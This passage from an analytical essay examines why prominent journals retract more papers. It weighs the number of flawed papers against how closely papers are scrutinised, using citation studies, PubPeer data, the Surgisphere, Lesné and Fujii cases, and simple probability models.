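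A paper that nobody has cited may still have had readers. Doctors, engineers and students read papers without writing any of their own, and a scientist who spots a serious flaw in a paper has a good reason not to cite it. Sasvári and Lendvai's sample includes about 12,400 uncited papers. Each must have come to somebody's attention to be retracted, but not necessarily because someone read it. A publisher may retract a paper because its peer reviewers were fake, or because a program matched its text to another article, without anyone having followed its argument.

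Citations also overstate how much scrutiny a paper gets. In the comments on his review, Davis quoted a 2011 conference paper by Budd and colleagues on how later articles used retracted ones. In 78% of cases, the retracted paper appeared only in a literature review or other background passage, and in 16% it had a substantive role. Of the 144 citing articles they examined that were published after the retractions, eight acknowledged that the paper had been retracted. Some of the others were probably finished before the notice came out, but many citations evidently come from people who have not looked at the paper recently, or perhaps ever.

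Uncited papers may still be checked. Batch retractions suggest that sleuths and software now examine obscure papers in large numbers. If so, these papers may receive more scrutiny of some kinds than the average cited paper does.

### Highly cited scientists

In *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) studied scientists instead of papers. They used a database of the top 2% of scientists in each subfield, ranked by a combination of several citation measures. They combined this with the Retraction Watch Database, which had 55,237 entries in August 2024. They removed entries that weren't retractions, papers that had since been republished, and retractions clearly not due to error by the authors. This left 39,468 retractions that they could link to Scopus.

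Ioannidis and colleagues found that 7,083 (3.3%) of the 217,097 scientists in the top group for citations over their whole careers had at least one retraction. Of the 223,152 in the top group for citations received in 2023 alone, 8,747 had at least one, which the researchers give as 4.0%. Both shares are far higher than the 0.12% of papers from 2021 that journals have retracted, but they are percentages of scientists, not papers, and a scientist who has published 200 papers has had 200 chances of a retraction.

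A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If every paper has the same independent probability *p* of being retracted, an author of *n* papers has at least one retraction with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Venturini and colleagues' data include about 31,000 retractions among 107 million works, an average *p* of 0.029%. At that rate, the chance of at least one retraction is 1.4% for an author of 50 papers, 3.3% for an author of 115 and 5.6% for an author of 200. Many scientists in the top 2% of their subfield have probably published more than 100 papers. Productivity could therefore explain the whole 3.3%, with no difference in the quality of their papers or in how closely people read them.

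The calculation is rough, mainly because it assumes retractions are independent, when they tend to cluster by author. If the same number of retractions fell on a third as many people, the share expected from productivity would drop from 3.3% to about 1%, well below the observed share. But the 107 million works include some kinds of publication that are rarely retracted, so *p* for research articles is probably higher, which would raise the expected share. A fair test would compare retractions per paper between highly cited scientists and others of the same age and field.

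Retractions were more frequent among prolific scientists, as the formula predicts, according to a summary by EASE. They were also more frequent among younger scientists, who have usually had less time to publish, so career productivity can't fully explain the pattern. A young scientist's papers are all fairly recent, and recent papers have a higher retraction rate than older ones. This might help explain both the higher rate among young scientists and why the share is higher for the 2023 list than for the career-long one. Scientists who often cited their own work also had more retractions. Some of them could be trying to inflate their citation counts, although prolific scientists also have more of their own papers to cite.

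The shares for individual countries deserve little weight. Two-thirds of the top-cited scientists in Senegal had a retraction, but that could be only two people out of three. EASE notes that databases sometimes attribute a retracted paper to the wrong person.

These results are compatible with Furman and colleagues' claim that prominence has no systematic effect. Their claim is about the chance that a given paper is retracted. That chance could be the same for a famous author and an unknown one, even though the famous author has many more papers that could be retracted.

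Retractions also remove some people from lists of highly cited scientists. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (2026) reports that several authors with many retractions were among the most cited over their careers, but only a minority were still on the latest single-year list. It cites an earlier analysis which found that authors lose about 10% of the citations to their other papers after a retraction, and 20% if the cause was misconduct. The 2023 list will therefore have lost some scientists because of their retractions, so its 4.0% may understate the connection between high citation and later retraction.

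According to the same 2026 paper, retracted trials should not be treated as a random sample of flawed trials. If prolific offenders are concentrated in some fields, the other fields may have received too little scrutiny.

### News and social media

Journalists and social media users can bring a paper to people who would never cite it. Northwestern University's *Flawed research not retracted fast enough to prevent spread of misinformation* (2022) describes a comparison of 2,830 retracted papers with 13,599 others with similar publication venues, dates, numbers of authors and author citation counts. The papers that journals later retracted tended to have significantly more initial mentions in news outlets, blogs, social media and sources such as Wikipedia.

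The researchers matched papers on their authors' citation counts, so the retracted papers probably did not attract more attention just because their authors were better known. But the comparison is ambiguous in the same way as early citations, because a surprising claim makes a good headline and is also more likely to be wrong.

A Stanford team found a similar pattern in an earlier study, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *Media and Social Media Attention to Retracted Articles According to Altmetric* (2021). Altmetric is a company that tracks mentions of papers online. Of 3,008 retracted articles published from 2010 to 2015, 56.1% had received some attention. The team also compared a random sample of 572 of them with unretracted articles from the same issue of the same journal. The retracted articles had drawn more attention, and about one in 20 had drawn far more than the rest, Times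 Higher Education reports in *Retractions of popular papers ‘often go unnoticed’*. *Science* and *Nature* had published the most of these popular articles.

The scores date from June 2018, after the retractions, so the retractions may have caused some of the extra attention. The study that Northwestern describes is stronger evidence on this point because it tracked mentions from publication onward.

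Zheng and colleagues asked whether attention speeds up retraction. They began with 15,461 retracted articles published from 2012 to 2021, excluding any whose notice covered more than one article. For each source of attention, they matched each highly mentioned article with three retracted articles that had no mentions. The matched articles were in the same field and had similar publication years, journal citation rates and author citation counts. To count as highly mentioned, an article needed at least nine mentions before its retraction when the source was news, or at least four posts when it was X.

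Articles with many mentions in the news or on X were retracted significantly sooner than the articles matched to them. Articles with many blog mentions were also retracted sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Articles that take longer to be retracted have more time to collect mentions, which should have made the highly mentioned articles look slower, so the evidence is stronger than it seems.

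The reasons for retraction differed between the two groups, however. Journals retracted 60.9% of the articles with many news mentions for mistakes, but only 32.0% of their matches. Retractions for mistakes took an average of 783 days, compared with 1,142 for falsification and manipulation and 1,291 for self-plagiarism. If the average delay for each reason were the same in both groups, the mix of reasons alone would make retraction about 110 days faster for the highly mentioned articles. Zheng and colleagues did not match articles on the reason for retraction, so at least part of the gap may have nothing to do with attention.

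They also used a program called SentiStrength to judge whether the mentions were critical, and it classified 89.3% of the articles with high news coverage as having negative mentions. The program uses a dictionary of words with positive or negative connotations, so it may rate a neutral story about a deadly disease as negative. The percentage of stories that questioned the research could be much lower. If many stories did question it, somebody had already noticed a problem before each one ran, and the coverage may have put pressure on the journal without helping anyone find the flaw.

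News coverage can have hastened only a few of the retractions, because 4.5% of the articles had any news mentions before they were retracted. By then, 29.3% had been mentioned on X. More than half had no recorded mentions in news, blogs or posts on X before or after retraction. Since all the articles were eventually retracted, the study cannot show whether attention makes retraction more likely.

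### Time to retraction

In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined in more detail whether prominent journals retract bad papers sooner, as the scrutiny explanation predicts. They used the same 2,047 retractions that Fang and colleagues had classified by cause. On average, the retractions came 32.9 months after publication.

| Cause of retraction | Articles | Average delay (months) | Correlation between delay and impact factor | Variance explained |
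|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 697 | 46.8 | −0.12 | 1.4% |
| Suspected fraud | 192 | 29.4 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| Plagiarism | 200 | 26.0 | −0.13 | 1.8% |
| Duplicate publication | 290 | 26.6 | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Error | 437 | 26.0 | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| All retractions | 2,047 | 32.9 | −0.03 | 0.1% |

A negative correlation means that journals with higher impact factors retracted papers faster. Across all retractions, there was no significant correlation. Scrutiny explained about 1% of the variance in delay in cases of fraud, though the abstract gives the impression that this figure applies to retractions in general. The correlation for plagiarism is borderline, and its significance depends on the choice of test.

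The three authors concluded from this that scrutiny is related to the risk of retraction for misconduct but isn't a major factor. The conclusion goes beyond the data, which include only retracted papers. The data can show how long journals took to retract those papers, but the risk of retraction also depends on the flawed papers that nobody caught. The authors acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their study doesn't address flawed work that hasn't been retracted.

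A simple model shows how much the missing papers could matter. Suppose that people detect flaws at a constant yearly rate λ, that journals retract at once, and that researchers look at the record *T* years after publication. The share of flawed papers retracted by then is

1 − e^(−λT),

and the average delay among the retracted ones is

1/λ − T ÷ (e^(λT) − 1).

When λ is small, this average is close to half of *T*, because most flaws go undetected and the few detections are spread almost evenly over the period. More scrutiny then produces more retractions without making them much faster. The table assumes that prominent journals receive three times as much scrutiny as ordinary ones, and that both groups have the same number of flawed papers and are observed for ten years.

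| | Yearly detection rate, ordinary and prominent | Flaws found in ten years | Average delay (years) | Variance in delay explained by prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most flaws are missed | 0.02 and 0.06 | 18% and 45% | 4.8 and 4.5 | 0.3% |
| Most flaws are found | 0.2 and 0.6 | 86% and nearly 100% | 3.4 and 1.6 | 15% |

In the first case, scrutiny gives prominent journals two and a half times as many retractions as ordinary ones, yet it explains less of the variance in delay than the 1% in the real data. A tiny correlation is evidence against the scrutiny explanation only if people eventually find most flaws.

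Journals seem to miss most fraud. Steen, Casadevall and Fang calculated that journals had retracted about 0.004% of the articles published from 1973 to 2011 (one in 23,799) because of fraud. They also cited a meta-analysis of surveys covering 11,647 scientists, which concluded that 2% had committed research fraud at least once. If each of those scientists had faked one paper out of 50 and all of them had worked alone, about 0.04% of papers would be fraudulent, ten times the share retracted. The number of papers per scientist is a guess, but it would have to be far too low for journals to have caught most fraud.

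Real delays also depend on things the model leaves out. Impact factor describes a journal's average paper, so it is a poor measure of how many people examined a particular one, which weakens any correlation. Close reading may also reveal subtle flaws after many years. In an obscure journal, nobody would have found those flaws and they would be missing from the data, so greater scrutiny could even lengthen the average delay in prominent journals.

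Authors with many retractions add further noise. Papers by authors with more than five retractions took an average of 52.4 months to be retracted, compared with 28.0 months for the rest. Of the 241 fraudulent papers that lasted at least five years before retraction, only 25 were by an author with a single retraction. For many of the others, the delay probably depends more on when the author was caught than on how closely anyone had read that paper. This can't be the main reason for the weak correlation, though, because the results were essentially the same when the three researchers excluded everyone with more than one retraction.

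Studies that describe retraction as fast can also miss retractions that come decades later. Furman and colleagues called the system expeditious because the average time to retraction was less than two years, although they limited the claim to errors that somebody eventually finds and noted that nobody can measure the total amount of false science. Steen, Casadevall and Fang estimated that half of the articles that require retraction are retracted within 20 months and 82.6% within five years. Their model assumed that journals would retract every such article within 200 months, or just under 17 years. But in Venturini and colleagues' later data, the median delay for retracted papers published in 1992 was about 21 years, so more than half of those retractions came after the model's limit.

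Whether delays have grown or shrunk depends on how one groups the papers. Steen, Casadevall and Fang found that the average delay fell from 49.8 months for articles published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for later ones, partly because the slowest retractions of recent papers hadn't happened yet. When they grouped the same papers by year of retraction, the average delay rose from 29.6 months before 2003 to 33.8 months in the following decade, as journals retracted older papers.

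Later studies disagree on whether impact factor is related to delay. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Rai and Sabharwal that found no correlation, and a 2021 study by Madhugiri and colleagues in which journals with higher impact factors retracted papers faster. They suggest that such journals may have more resources or more reputation at stake. Either would make a journal respond to a complaint more quickly, but would not help anyone find the flaw sooner.

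## How reported flaws become corrections or retractions

Prominent journals may retract more papers because they are readier to act on complaints. In *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, Fanelli (2013) cited surveys which had found that high-impact journals were more likely to have clear policies on misconduct, and called this explanation simple and largely overlooked. Without a written procedure, an editor may not know whom to contact, what evidence to request or whether the authors can veto a retraction, and may find it easier to let the matter drop.

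### The case for readier journals

Fanelli gave the idea only a few lines. Most of his essay is about why retractions have become more common. He argued that journals had become more willing to retract and that there was little evidence that misconduct had increased.

Fanelli's data came from Web of Science, which held about 304,000 correction notices, 2,294 of them retractions. From 1980 onward, the frequency of retractions grew by about 20% a year, while that of other corrections barely changed. He reasoned that if scientists had become more careless or dishonest, minor errors should have multiplied along with serious ones. He also found that many more journals were retracting papers in 2012 than in 1992, but that the number of retractions per retracting journal had grown by less than 1% a year.

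This last finding is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out journals with no retractions in a given year, and when retractions are rare, nearly all the remaining journals have exactly one. If journals retract an average of λ papers a year and retractions are independent, the average among journals with at least one is

λ ÷ (1 − e^(−λ)).

If retractions occur at random across journals and editors don't change how they behave, a tenfold increase in fraud that raises the average from 0.02 to 0.2 retractions per journal would raise the number of retractions per retracting journal by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10. The share of journals that retract something would rise from 2% to 18%. Fanelli saw this pattern as a sign that editors had changed, but more misconduct would produce it too.

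Ferric Fang raised other objections in Retraction Watch's *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, a post about the essay. He pointed out that most corrections are trivial, so a large number of them could hide a rise in misconduct. In his data, *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell* and *PNAS* had retracted one paper from before 1980 for fraud or suspected fraud, compared with 6 from the 1980s, 16 from the 1990s and 42 from the 2000s. Fanelli replied that such figures are not evidence of how common misconduct is. He wrote that using them that way is like blaming active citizens and a growing police force for a rise in reported crime. The two never agreed about misconduct, but Fang accepted that journals had become more willing to retract papers.

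### Written policies

A change over time does not show that prominent journals are more willing to retract than ordinary ones. Resnik, Wager and Kissling (2015), in *Retraction policies of top scientific journals ranked by impact factor*, contacted the editors of the 200 science journals with the highest impact factors in 2012. Of the 147 that replied, 95 (65%) had a retraction policy, and 94% of those policies let editors retract an article without its authors' consent. Among all 200 journals, the share with a policy could be from 48% to 74%, depending on how many of those that did not reply had one.

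Most of the journals without a retraction policy specialized in review articles, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Policies on retraction of articles*. Reviews summarize other people's studies, so their editors rarely encounter fabricated data. Retraction policies were therefore probably more common among top journals that publish original research than the overall figure suggests.

The survey included no ordinary journals for comparison, but an earlier one led by Resnik did. It went to 399 journals of widely varying rank. About half responded, and 47.7% of those had a formal misconduct policy. *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals* (Bosch, Hernández and colleagues, 2012) notes that impact factor was the only variable significantly associated with having a policy. The association was modest, with ten extra points of impact factor multiplying the odds of having a policy by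 1.49.

Given those odds, written policies probably explain only part of why high-impact journals retract more often. The average impact factor in that survey was about 2. If 47.7% of journals at that level have a policy, the odds ratio implies 58% at an impact factor of 12 and 82% at 42. Even if journals without a policy never retracted anything, journals with an impact factor of 42 would retract only 1.7 times as often as those at 2. Sebo's figures for general medicine suggest that the leading journals retract about three times as often as a broader group in the same field.

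Timing is also a problem for Fanelli's explanation. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the 65% in the 2015 survey was triple the share in a 2004 survey of 122 biomedical journals. For that earlier survey, *Retraction policies of high-impact biomedical journals*, Atlas (2004) read the journals' instructions to authors and contacted the editors of those that did not mention retraction. Roughly four in five major biomedical journals thus had no retraction policy early in the decade that Fang and Casadevall studied, when the link with impact factor was already strong. Prominent journals may still have been readier to retract, because they had experienced staff or cared about their reputation, but written rules can't have been the main reason.

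In December 2011, Bosch and colleagues searched the websites of 399 biomedical journals, most of them among the top 15 in their category. Only 44.9% described any procedure for responding to misconduct, and 30.8% mentioned retraction. Journals with a procedure did not have significantly higher impact factors than those without, though impact factors did differ between journals that mentioned fabrication or image manipulation and those that did not. Having a procedure was more clearly linked to endorsing guidelines from an outside body, such as COPE. Of the journals that endorsed such guidelines, 57.1% had a procedure, compared with 27.0% of the rest.

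### Differences between publishers

Many journals take their rules from their publisher. Bosch and colleagues found that 39.7% of Wiley-Blackwell's journals listed expressions of concern among their possible responses to misconduct, compared with 12.2% of Elsevier's. Elsevier's journals were more likely to use a plagiarism-checking service (36.7% versus 16.9%). Elsevier asked all its journals to join COPE in 2008, but the request seemed to have little effect on their policies. Two prominent journals may differ in how they handle complaints because different companies own them.

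*Correction of the scientific production* rates publishers on how they handled 4,844 retractions listed in PubMed. The retracted papers came from 366 publishers, but 88% came from the 45 publishers with more than ten retractions each. The score combines the speed of retraction, the share of retractions that began without the authors' participation, the clarity of the notices, and whether the notices identify who was responsible. It covers only papers that a publisher retracted, so a publisher that ignored nine complaints and handled the tenth quickly and openly could score well.

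Staff and software also affect what publishers can do. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), current and former editors-in-chief of *Fundamental & Clinical Pharmacology*, write in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that their publisher, Wiley, employs nearly 30 people in its research integrity department, and that Wiley and several other large publishers use software to screen submissions. They report that their journal rejected 10% to 15% of submissions over ethical concerns before any other evaluation. Fang told Retraction Watch that journals catch suspected fraud before publication and that these cases never appear in the retraction data. A diligent journal may therefore have few retractions because it stops bad papers earlier.

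Some journals may also have reason to avoid retracting papers. Zimmer and Bousquet write that Clarivate removed 82 journals from Web of Science in 2023 and 128 in 2025, which left them without an impact factor. Some observers fear that journals will now hesitate to retract papers in case it damages their metrics, but Clarivate estimates that the impact factor would fall for only one journal in a hundred, and by less than 3% for half of those.

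### Papers criticized on PubPeer

A better way to measure journals' readiness to act is to start with complaints and see what journals do about them. PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on published papers, including anonymously. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, used keywords to classify 17,244 papers by what commenters had written about them. When they sorted a sample by hand, the results matched the keyword classification about 88% of the time.

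The two researchers thought that comments on 14,290 papers raised problems that deserved a notice. Most of the comments alleged manipulated data or images, and others concerned plagiarism, fake peer review, faulty methods or honest errors. Journals had published a correction, an expression of concern or a retraction for 21.5% of these papers. Some accusations are mistaken, so this figure doesn't measure how often journals fixed genuine flaws. Some editors may also never have seen the comments. The Scientist's *How long is too long* reports mixed answers from a handful of journals asked whether they monitored sites like PubPeer.

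The 21.5% also includes papers whose cases were still open. The researchers collected the comments in 2019 and early 2020. Corrections came an average of 296 days after a comment, and retractions came 541 days after. The researchers extended the trend from earlier years and estimated that 34% of the criticized papers from 2019 would eventually receive a notice. The delays between comment and notice are only a rough substitute for the missing data on how long journals take to respond, because an editor may have heard about a problem long before or long after the PubPeer comment.

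Journals respond much more often when an official body has already investigated. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite a study by Resnik and Dinse in which 127 of 174 fraudulent publications (73%) had received a notice, and another by Neale and colleagues in which 83% had. The share was 23% for papers that a blog had criticized. Investigated cases are probably clearer than the average online complaint, which would explain some of the gap, but editors also depend on institutions for evidence they can't obtain themselves. Of the notices Grieneisen and Zhang collected that involved alleged misconduct, 38% mentioned that local authorities had helped investigate or supplied evidence.

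Ortega and Delgado-Quirós also compared journals by dividing them into quarters using SCImago Journal Rank, which counts citations but gives more weight to those from journals with a greater reputation.

| Journal rank | Papers criticized | Share with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 11,328 | 23.1% |
| Second quarter | 2,091 | 15.9% |
| Third quarter | 410 | 17.3% |
| Bottom quarter | 122 | 13.9% |
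| Not ranked | 339 | 10.0% |

The top quarter of journals accounts for about 44% of all papers but 79.3% of those seriously criticized on PubPeer. A paper in one of these journals was therefore about 4.9 times as likely to draw serious criticism there as a paper elsewhere. Once criticized, it was 1.5 times as likely to receive a notice. Most of the difference in notices thus arises before the journal makes any decision, because commenters report many more problems in top journals. Papers in these journals may have more flaws, or more people may be checking them.

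The ratio of 4.9 is approximate. More than half of the criticized papers are in the life sciences, and if top journals publish more than 44% of the papers in those fields, the true ratio is smaller.

The difference in response is probably real, even though commenters make different accusations about different journals. They alleged plagiarism and similar publishing fraud in 37% of the criticized papers in the bottom quarter of journals and 9% of those in the top quarter. These accusations led to a notice more often than accusations of manipulation did (29% versus 21%). If journals differed only in the kinds of accusations they faced, the bottom quarter would have issued notices for about 24% of its criticized papers and the top quarter for 21%. In fact, the top quarter responded considerably more often. This supports part of Fanelli's explanation, although the bottom quarter had so few criticized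 papers that its response rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

Rates vary more between individual journals than between the quarters. The *Journal of Biological Chemistry* had issued notices for 38.2% of its 751 criticized papers and *PLOS ONE* for 36.3% of its 526, compared with 22.6% at *PNAS*, 15.3% at *Blood*, 14.3% at *Oncogene* and 13.0% at *Oncotarget*. The order does not follow prestige, since *PLOS ONE* accepts sound research whether or not it seems important and has a much lower impact factor than *PNAS* or *Blood*.

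Prominent journals do not always act faster. *A systematic review of ENT retractions* examined 225 retracted articles on ear, nose and throat medicine and found that retractions took longer in journals with higher impact factors.

### Where corrections fall

Prominent journals differ from others more in their corrections than in their retractions. In Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's data, journals in the top quarter had corrected 10.7% of their criticized papers, compared with 4.1% in the bottom quarter and almost none among unranked journals. The share retracted did not fall steadily with rank. It was at most 12.4% in the top quarter (the share left after subtracting corrections from all notices), 15.9% in the third quarter and 8.2% in the bottom quarter.

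Journals in the third quarter were more likely to retract a criticized paper than journals in the top quarter. This counts against the idea that prominent journals have more retractions because they are readier to retract. Third-quarter journals hardly ever issued a correction instead. Their notices covered 17.3% of criticized papers, and at most six of the 410 papers were corrected. Top journals seem readier to act mainly because they are more willing to issue corrections.

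A correction can involve a serious problem. Nearly half of the notices for papers accused of manipulation were corrections. Authors who used an image twice, for example, may say, perhaps truthfully, that they mixed up two files, and the journal prints a replacement. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós suggest that some journals remove a troublesome image to avoid retracting the whole paper. They also note that accusations of manipulation are especially common in top journals, which could explain some of the extra corrections there.

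If journals sometimes correct papers they should retract, the steady correction rate Fanelli reported is hard to interpret. He did not examine what the notices said, and he acknowledged that the errors behind them could have become more or less serious. He also found that corrections are common well outside biomedicine. Physics had the most, with 38,899, followed by chemistry with 31,463 and engineering with 22,521. These are totals, so they do not show which field corrects the largest share of its papers.

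### Published critiques

A reader who wants to criticize a paper can also ask the journal to publish the criticism, usually as a letter or commentary. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the policies of 330 journals, the top 15 in each of 22 disciplines. Of these, 207 (63%) accepted critiques of papers they had published. Many limited the length of critiques and how long after publication they could be submitted. The median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks, and the strictest limits were 175 words and two weeks.

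Journals' deadlines for critiques make it easier to report flaws that a reader can see on the page than flaws found by repeating the work. A laboratory may need a year to find out that it can't repeat an experiment, and by then most journals with deadlines would no longer consider a letter about it. Every clinical medicine journal accepted critiques, but their median deadline was only four weeks.

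Few papers receive published critiques, even in journals that accept them. Hardwicke and colleagues sampled 2,066 research articles published in such journals in 2018 and found critiques of 39 (1.9%). The criticized authors replied to 44 of the 58 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they stood by their conclusions. A published critique therefore often leads to no change in the original paper. The study covered only top-ranked journals, so it can't show whether ordinary ones are more or less open to criticism.

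### The Surgisphere papers

Three well-known cases show who finds flaws and why they look. On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of COVID-19 patients that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. It reportedly used the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals, supplied by Surgisphere, a small American company. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial.

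Researchers testing the drug now had to decide whether to keep giving it to patients, so they had an urgent reason to examine the paper. James Watson, a statistician at a Bangkok research unit that was running its own trial, organized an open letter listing problems with the data, and more than 100 scientists signed it. Journalists at *The Guardian* noticed that the study reported more deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by the same date.

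Surgisphere's coauthors arranged an independent audit, but the company refused to give the auditors its full data. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on June 4, 13 days after publishing it. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a May 1 study of heart disease and COVID-19 that also relied on Surgisphere's data. Doubts about that study became widespread only after the *Lancet* paper had brought the company's data under suspicion.

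### The Lesné paper

In March 2006, *Nature* published a paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and elsewhere. They reported that a form of the protein amyloid beta impaired memory in rats. Amyloid beta builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and the paper seemed to identify a cause of their memory loss. Other scientists had cited it about 2,300 times by 2022.

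The images came under serious public scrutiny only around that time. A lawyer had hired Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, to examine research behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug. During that work, he found comments on PubPeer about other papers by Lesné, which led him to the one in *Nature*. *Science* published an investigation based on his findings in July 2022. *Nature* alerted its readers that month and retracted the paper in June 2024, 18 years after publishing it. Ashe accepted that someone had manipulated images but maintained that this did not change the conclusions. Lesné was the only author who disagreed with the retraction.

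Some laboratories had looked for the protein without finding it. But a failed attempt is ambiguous, because the second laboratory may have used a different method or made a mistake. Scientists also often leave such results unpublished. Someone had to look specifically for altered images to find evidence that the journal couldn't attribute to a difference in technique.

### Yoshitaka Fujii's trials

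In 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues questioned Fujii's trials of drugs for nausea after surgery in a letter to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia*. They wrote that his results were implausibly neat, with nearly identical rates of side effects in group after group. The journal published the letter with a reply from Fujii, and journals kept publishing his trials for years.

The British anesthetist John Carlisle published a much more detailed analysis of 168 of Fujii's trials in 2012. When researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups differ slightly in average age, weight and so on. In Fujii's trials, these differences did not vary as they would by chance. No single trial could prove this, because groups are sometimes very similar by luck. But if one honest trial in ten has groups as similar as those in a suspicious paper, the chance that ten independent honest trials all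 do is one in ten billion.

A committee of the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists then examined 212 of Fujii's papers. It concluded that 172 contained fabricated data, and it could clear only three. The committee checked the papers because Fujii had written them, although most had appeared in specialist journals and were not especially famous.

### What prompted the checking

| Case | Who found the problem | Why they looked | How long it took |
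|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | Trial researchers, statisticians and journalists | The result was halting trials of the drug | 13 days in *The Lancet*, 34 in the *New England Journal* |
| Lesné | A neurologist who examined images | Doubts about related research and other papers by Lesné | 18 years |
| Fujii | Anesthetists who compared many of his trials | Suspiciously regular results | 12 years from the first published warning to the main investigation |

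Citations are a poor guide to scrutiny in these cases. *The Lancet*'s paper had been out for less than two weeks, too short a time for most researchers to cite it in a journal article. People cited the *Nature* paper for 16 years, but most of them had no reason to compare bands in its images. A scientist who mentions a finding in an introduction has little to lose if it turns out to be wrong, far less than a doctor who has to decide whether to stop a trial.

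Trying to use or test a result reveals more than mentioning it, but how much more depends on how easily and clearly evidence can show that the result is wrong. The Surgisphere figures could be compared with published death counts in a few hours. Checking the Alzheimer's finding required animals, antibodies and months of work, and failure to reproduce it still left room for doubt.

In all three cases, suspicion about one paper led to the rechecking of others with the same author or data source. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* lists such rechecking among the causes of the rise in retractions. Journals also seem to respond more thoroughly in these cases. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite a study by Elia and colleagues of a single misconduct case, in which journals had retracted 90% of the articles that warranted retraction.

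Citations and scrutiny can move in opposite directions, because after a retraction an author's other papers can lose citations just when investigators have most reason to check them. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) estimates that loss at an average of 6.9% a year for each earlier paper, compared with closely matched papers. The loss disappeared when authors reported the error themselves, which gives honest authors some incentive to come forward. But authors who report their own errors may also be more likely to have made innocent mistakes.

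Three chosen cases can't show how often any of this happens. They are famous because someone exposed the papers, and there is no list of equally flawed papers that went unnoticed. Other cases could also have given a different impression. Many retractions result from honest errors or copied text, and those rarely attract journalists. The three cases also don't show whether *Nature* and *The Lancet* publish more flawed papers than other journals.

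## Models and arguments that separate errors from scrutiny

Individual cases can't show how much of a gap in retraction rates comes from flaws and how much from scrutiny, so some researchers have tried to work it out from the rates themselves. Let *q* be the share of a journal's papers that have a flaw, *d* the detection probability, and *w* the share of reported flaws for which the journal retracts the paper. The retraction rate is then

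r = q × d × w.

Suppose a prominent journal retracts 2 papers per 1,000 and an ordinary one retracts 0.2. The tenfold gap is the product of three ratios:

(q₁ ÷ q₂) × (d₁ ÷ d₂) × (w₁ ÷ w₂) = 10.

One equation with three unknowns has infinitely many solutions. The prominent journal could have ten times as many flaws as the other journal and otherwise be identical. It could also have half as many flaws, if its readers were five times as likely to detect each one and its editors four times as likely to retract. Retraction rates alone therefore don't even show which journal publishes better papers.

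Measuring one of the factors narrows the possibilities. In the PubPeer data, papers in the top quarter of journals draw serious criticism about 4.9 times as often as papers in the rest, and the criticism is acted on about 1.5 times as often. If the accusations were equally accurate everywhere, 4.9 is the combined ratio for flaws and detection. That could mean 4.9 times as many flaws, 4.9 times the detection probability, or anything in between.

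An independent estimate of *q* would help, but such estimates vary widely. James Heathers, a sleuth and psychologist, averaged the results of 12 existing studies covering about 75,000 papers and concluded that one paper in seven may be at least partly fake. He called his method "wildly nonsystematic", according to Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake*. Journals have retracted about 0.12% of the papers from 2021, which would be 6% of the seriously flawed ones if 2% of papers had a serious flaw, but less than 1% of them if one in seven did.

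### How detection depends on readers

The simplest model of detection assumes that *n* people read a paper carefully and that each has the same chance *h* of noticing and reporting a flaw. All of them miss it with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−hn) when *h* is small. The detection probability is therefore

d = 1 − e^(−hn).

The table compares three imaginary journals. In each, 5% of papers have a flaw, each careful reading has a 2% chance of exposing it, and the editors retract every paper that a reader reports.

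| Careful readings per paper | Detection probability | Retractions per 1,000 papers | Flawed share of the remaining papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 43 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 9 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 4.9% |

The journal with the most readers retracts about 44 times as many papers as the one with the fewest, although both published the same number of flawed papers. It has by far the worst retraction record, even though the papers it has not retracted are by far the most reliable.

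The last column suggests that the rival explanations could be tested by checking the unretracted papers in both journals for flaws. Now suppose that readers detect 20% of flaws in every journal, but that 10% of a prominent journal's papers have a flaw, compared with 1% of an ordinary journal's. The prominent journal again retracts more papers (20 per 1,000 compared with 2), but this time its remaining papers are worse, with flaws in 8.2% of them compared with 0.8% of the ordinary journal's.

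The model assumes that all flaws are equally visible, but a reader may spot an impossible percentage in a minute and have no way to tell that a measurement is invented. If half the flaws were twice as easy to spot as in the table and the other half were impossible to spot, detection rates would be 49%, 16% and 2%. The gap between the most-read and least-read journals would shrink from 44-fold to 25-fold, because extra readers would find none of the undetectable flaws.

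The formula also assumes that readers work independently. Specialists who trained in the same methods may share the same blind spots, so the hundredth reading adds less than the formula implies. Readers may also leave the checking to each other, since it takes time they could spend on their own discoveries. *Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models that trade-off. In another economic model, Verbeck (2018) found that the amount of undetected faulty research can increase with the number of interested readers, because each hopes someone else will check it. An author might even exaggerate a fraud to attract more readers and so reduce the risk of getting caught.

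A simpler game shows how this could happen. Suppose that the exposure of a flaw is worth ten times as much to each reader as checking costs, that any check would reveal the flaw, and that nobody knows who else will check. Each reader then checks with whatever probability makes checking and waiting equally attractive. The chance that nobody checks is

0.1^(n ÷ (n − 1)),

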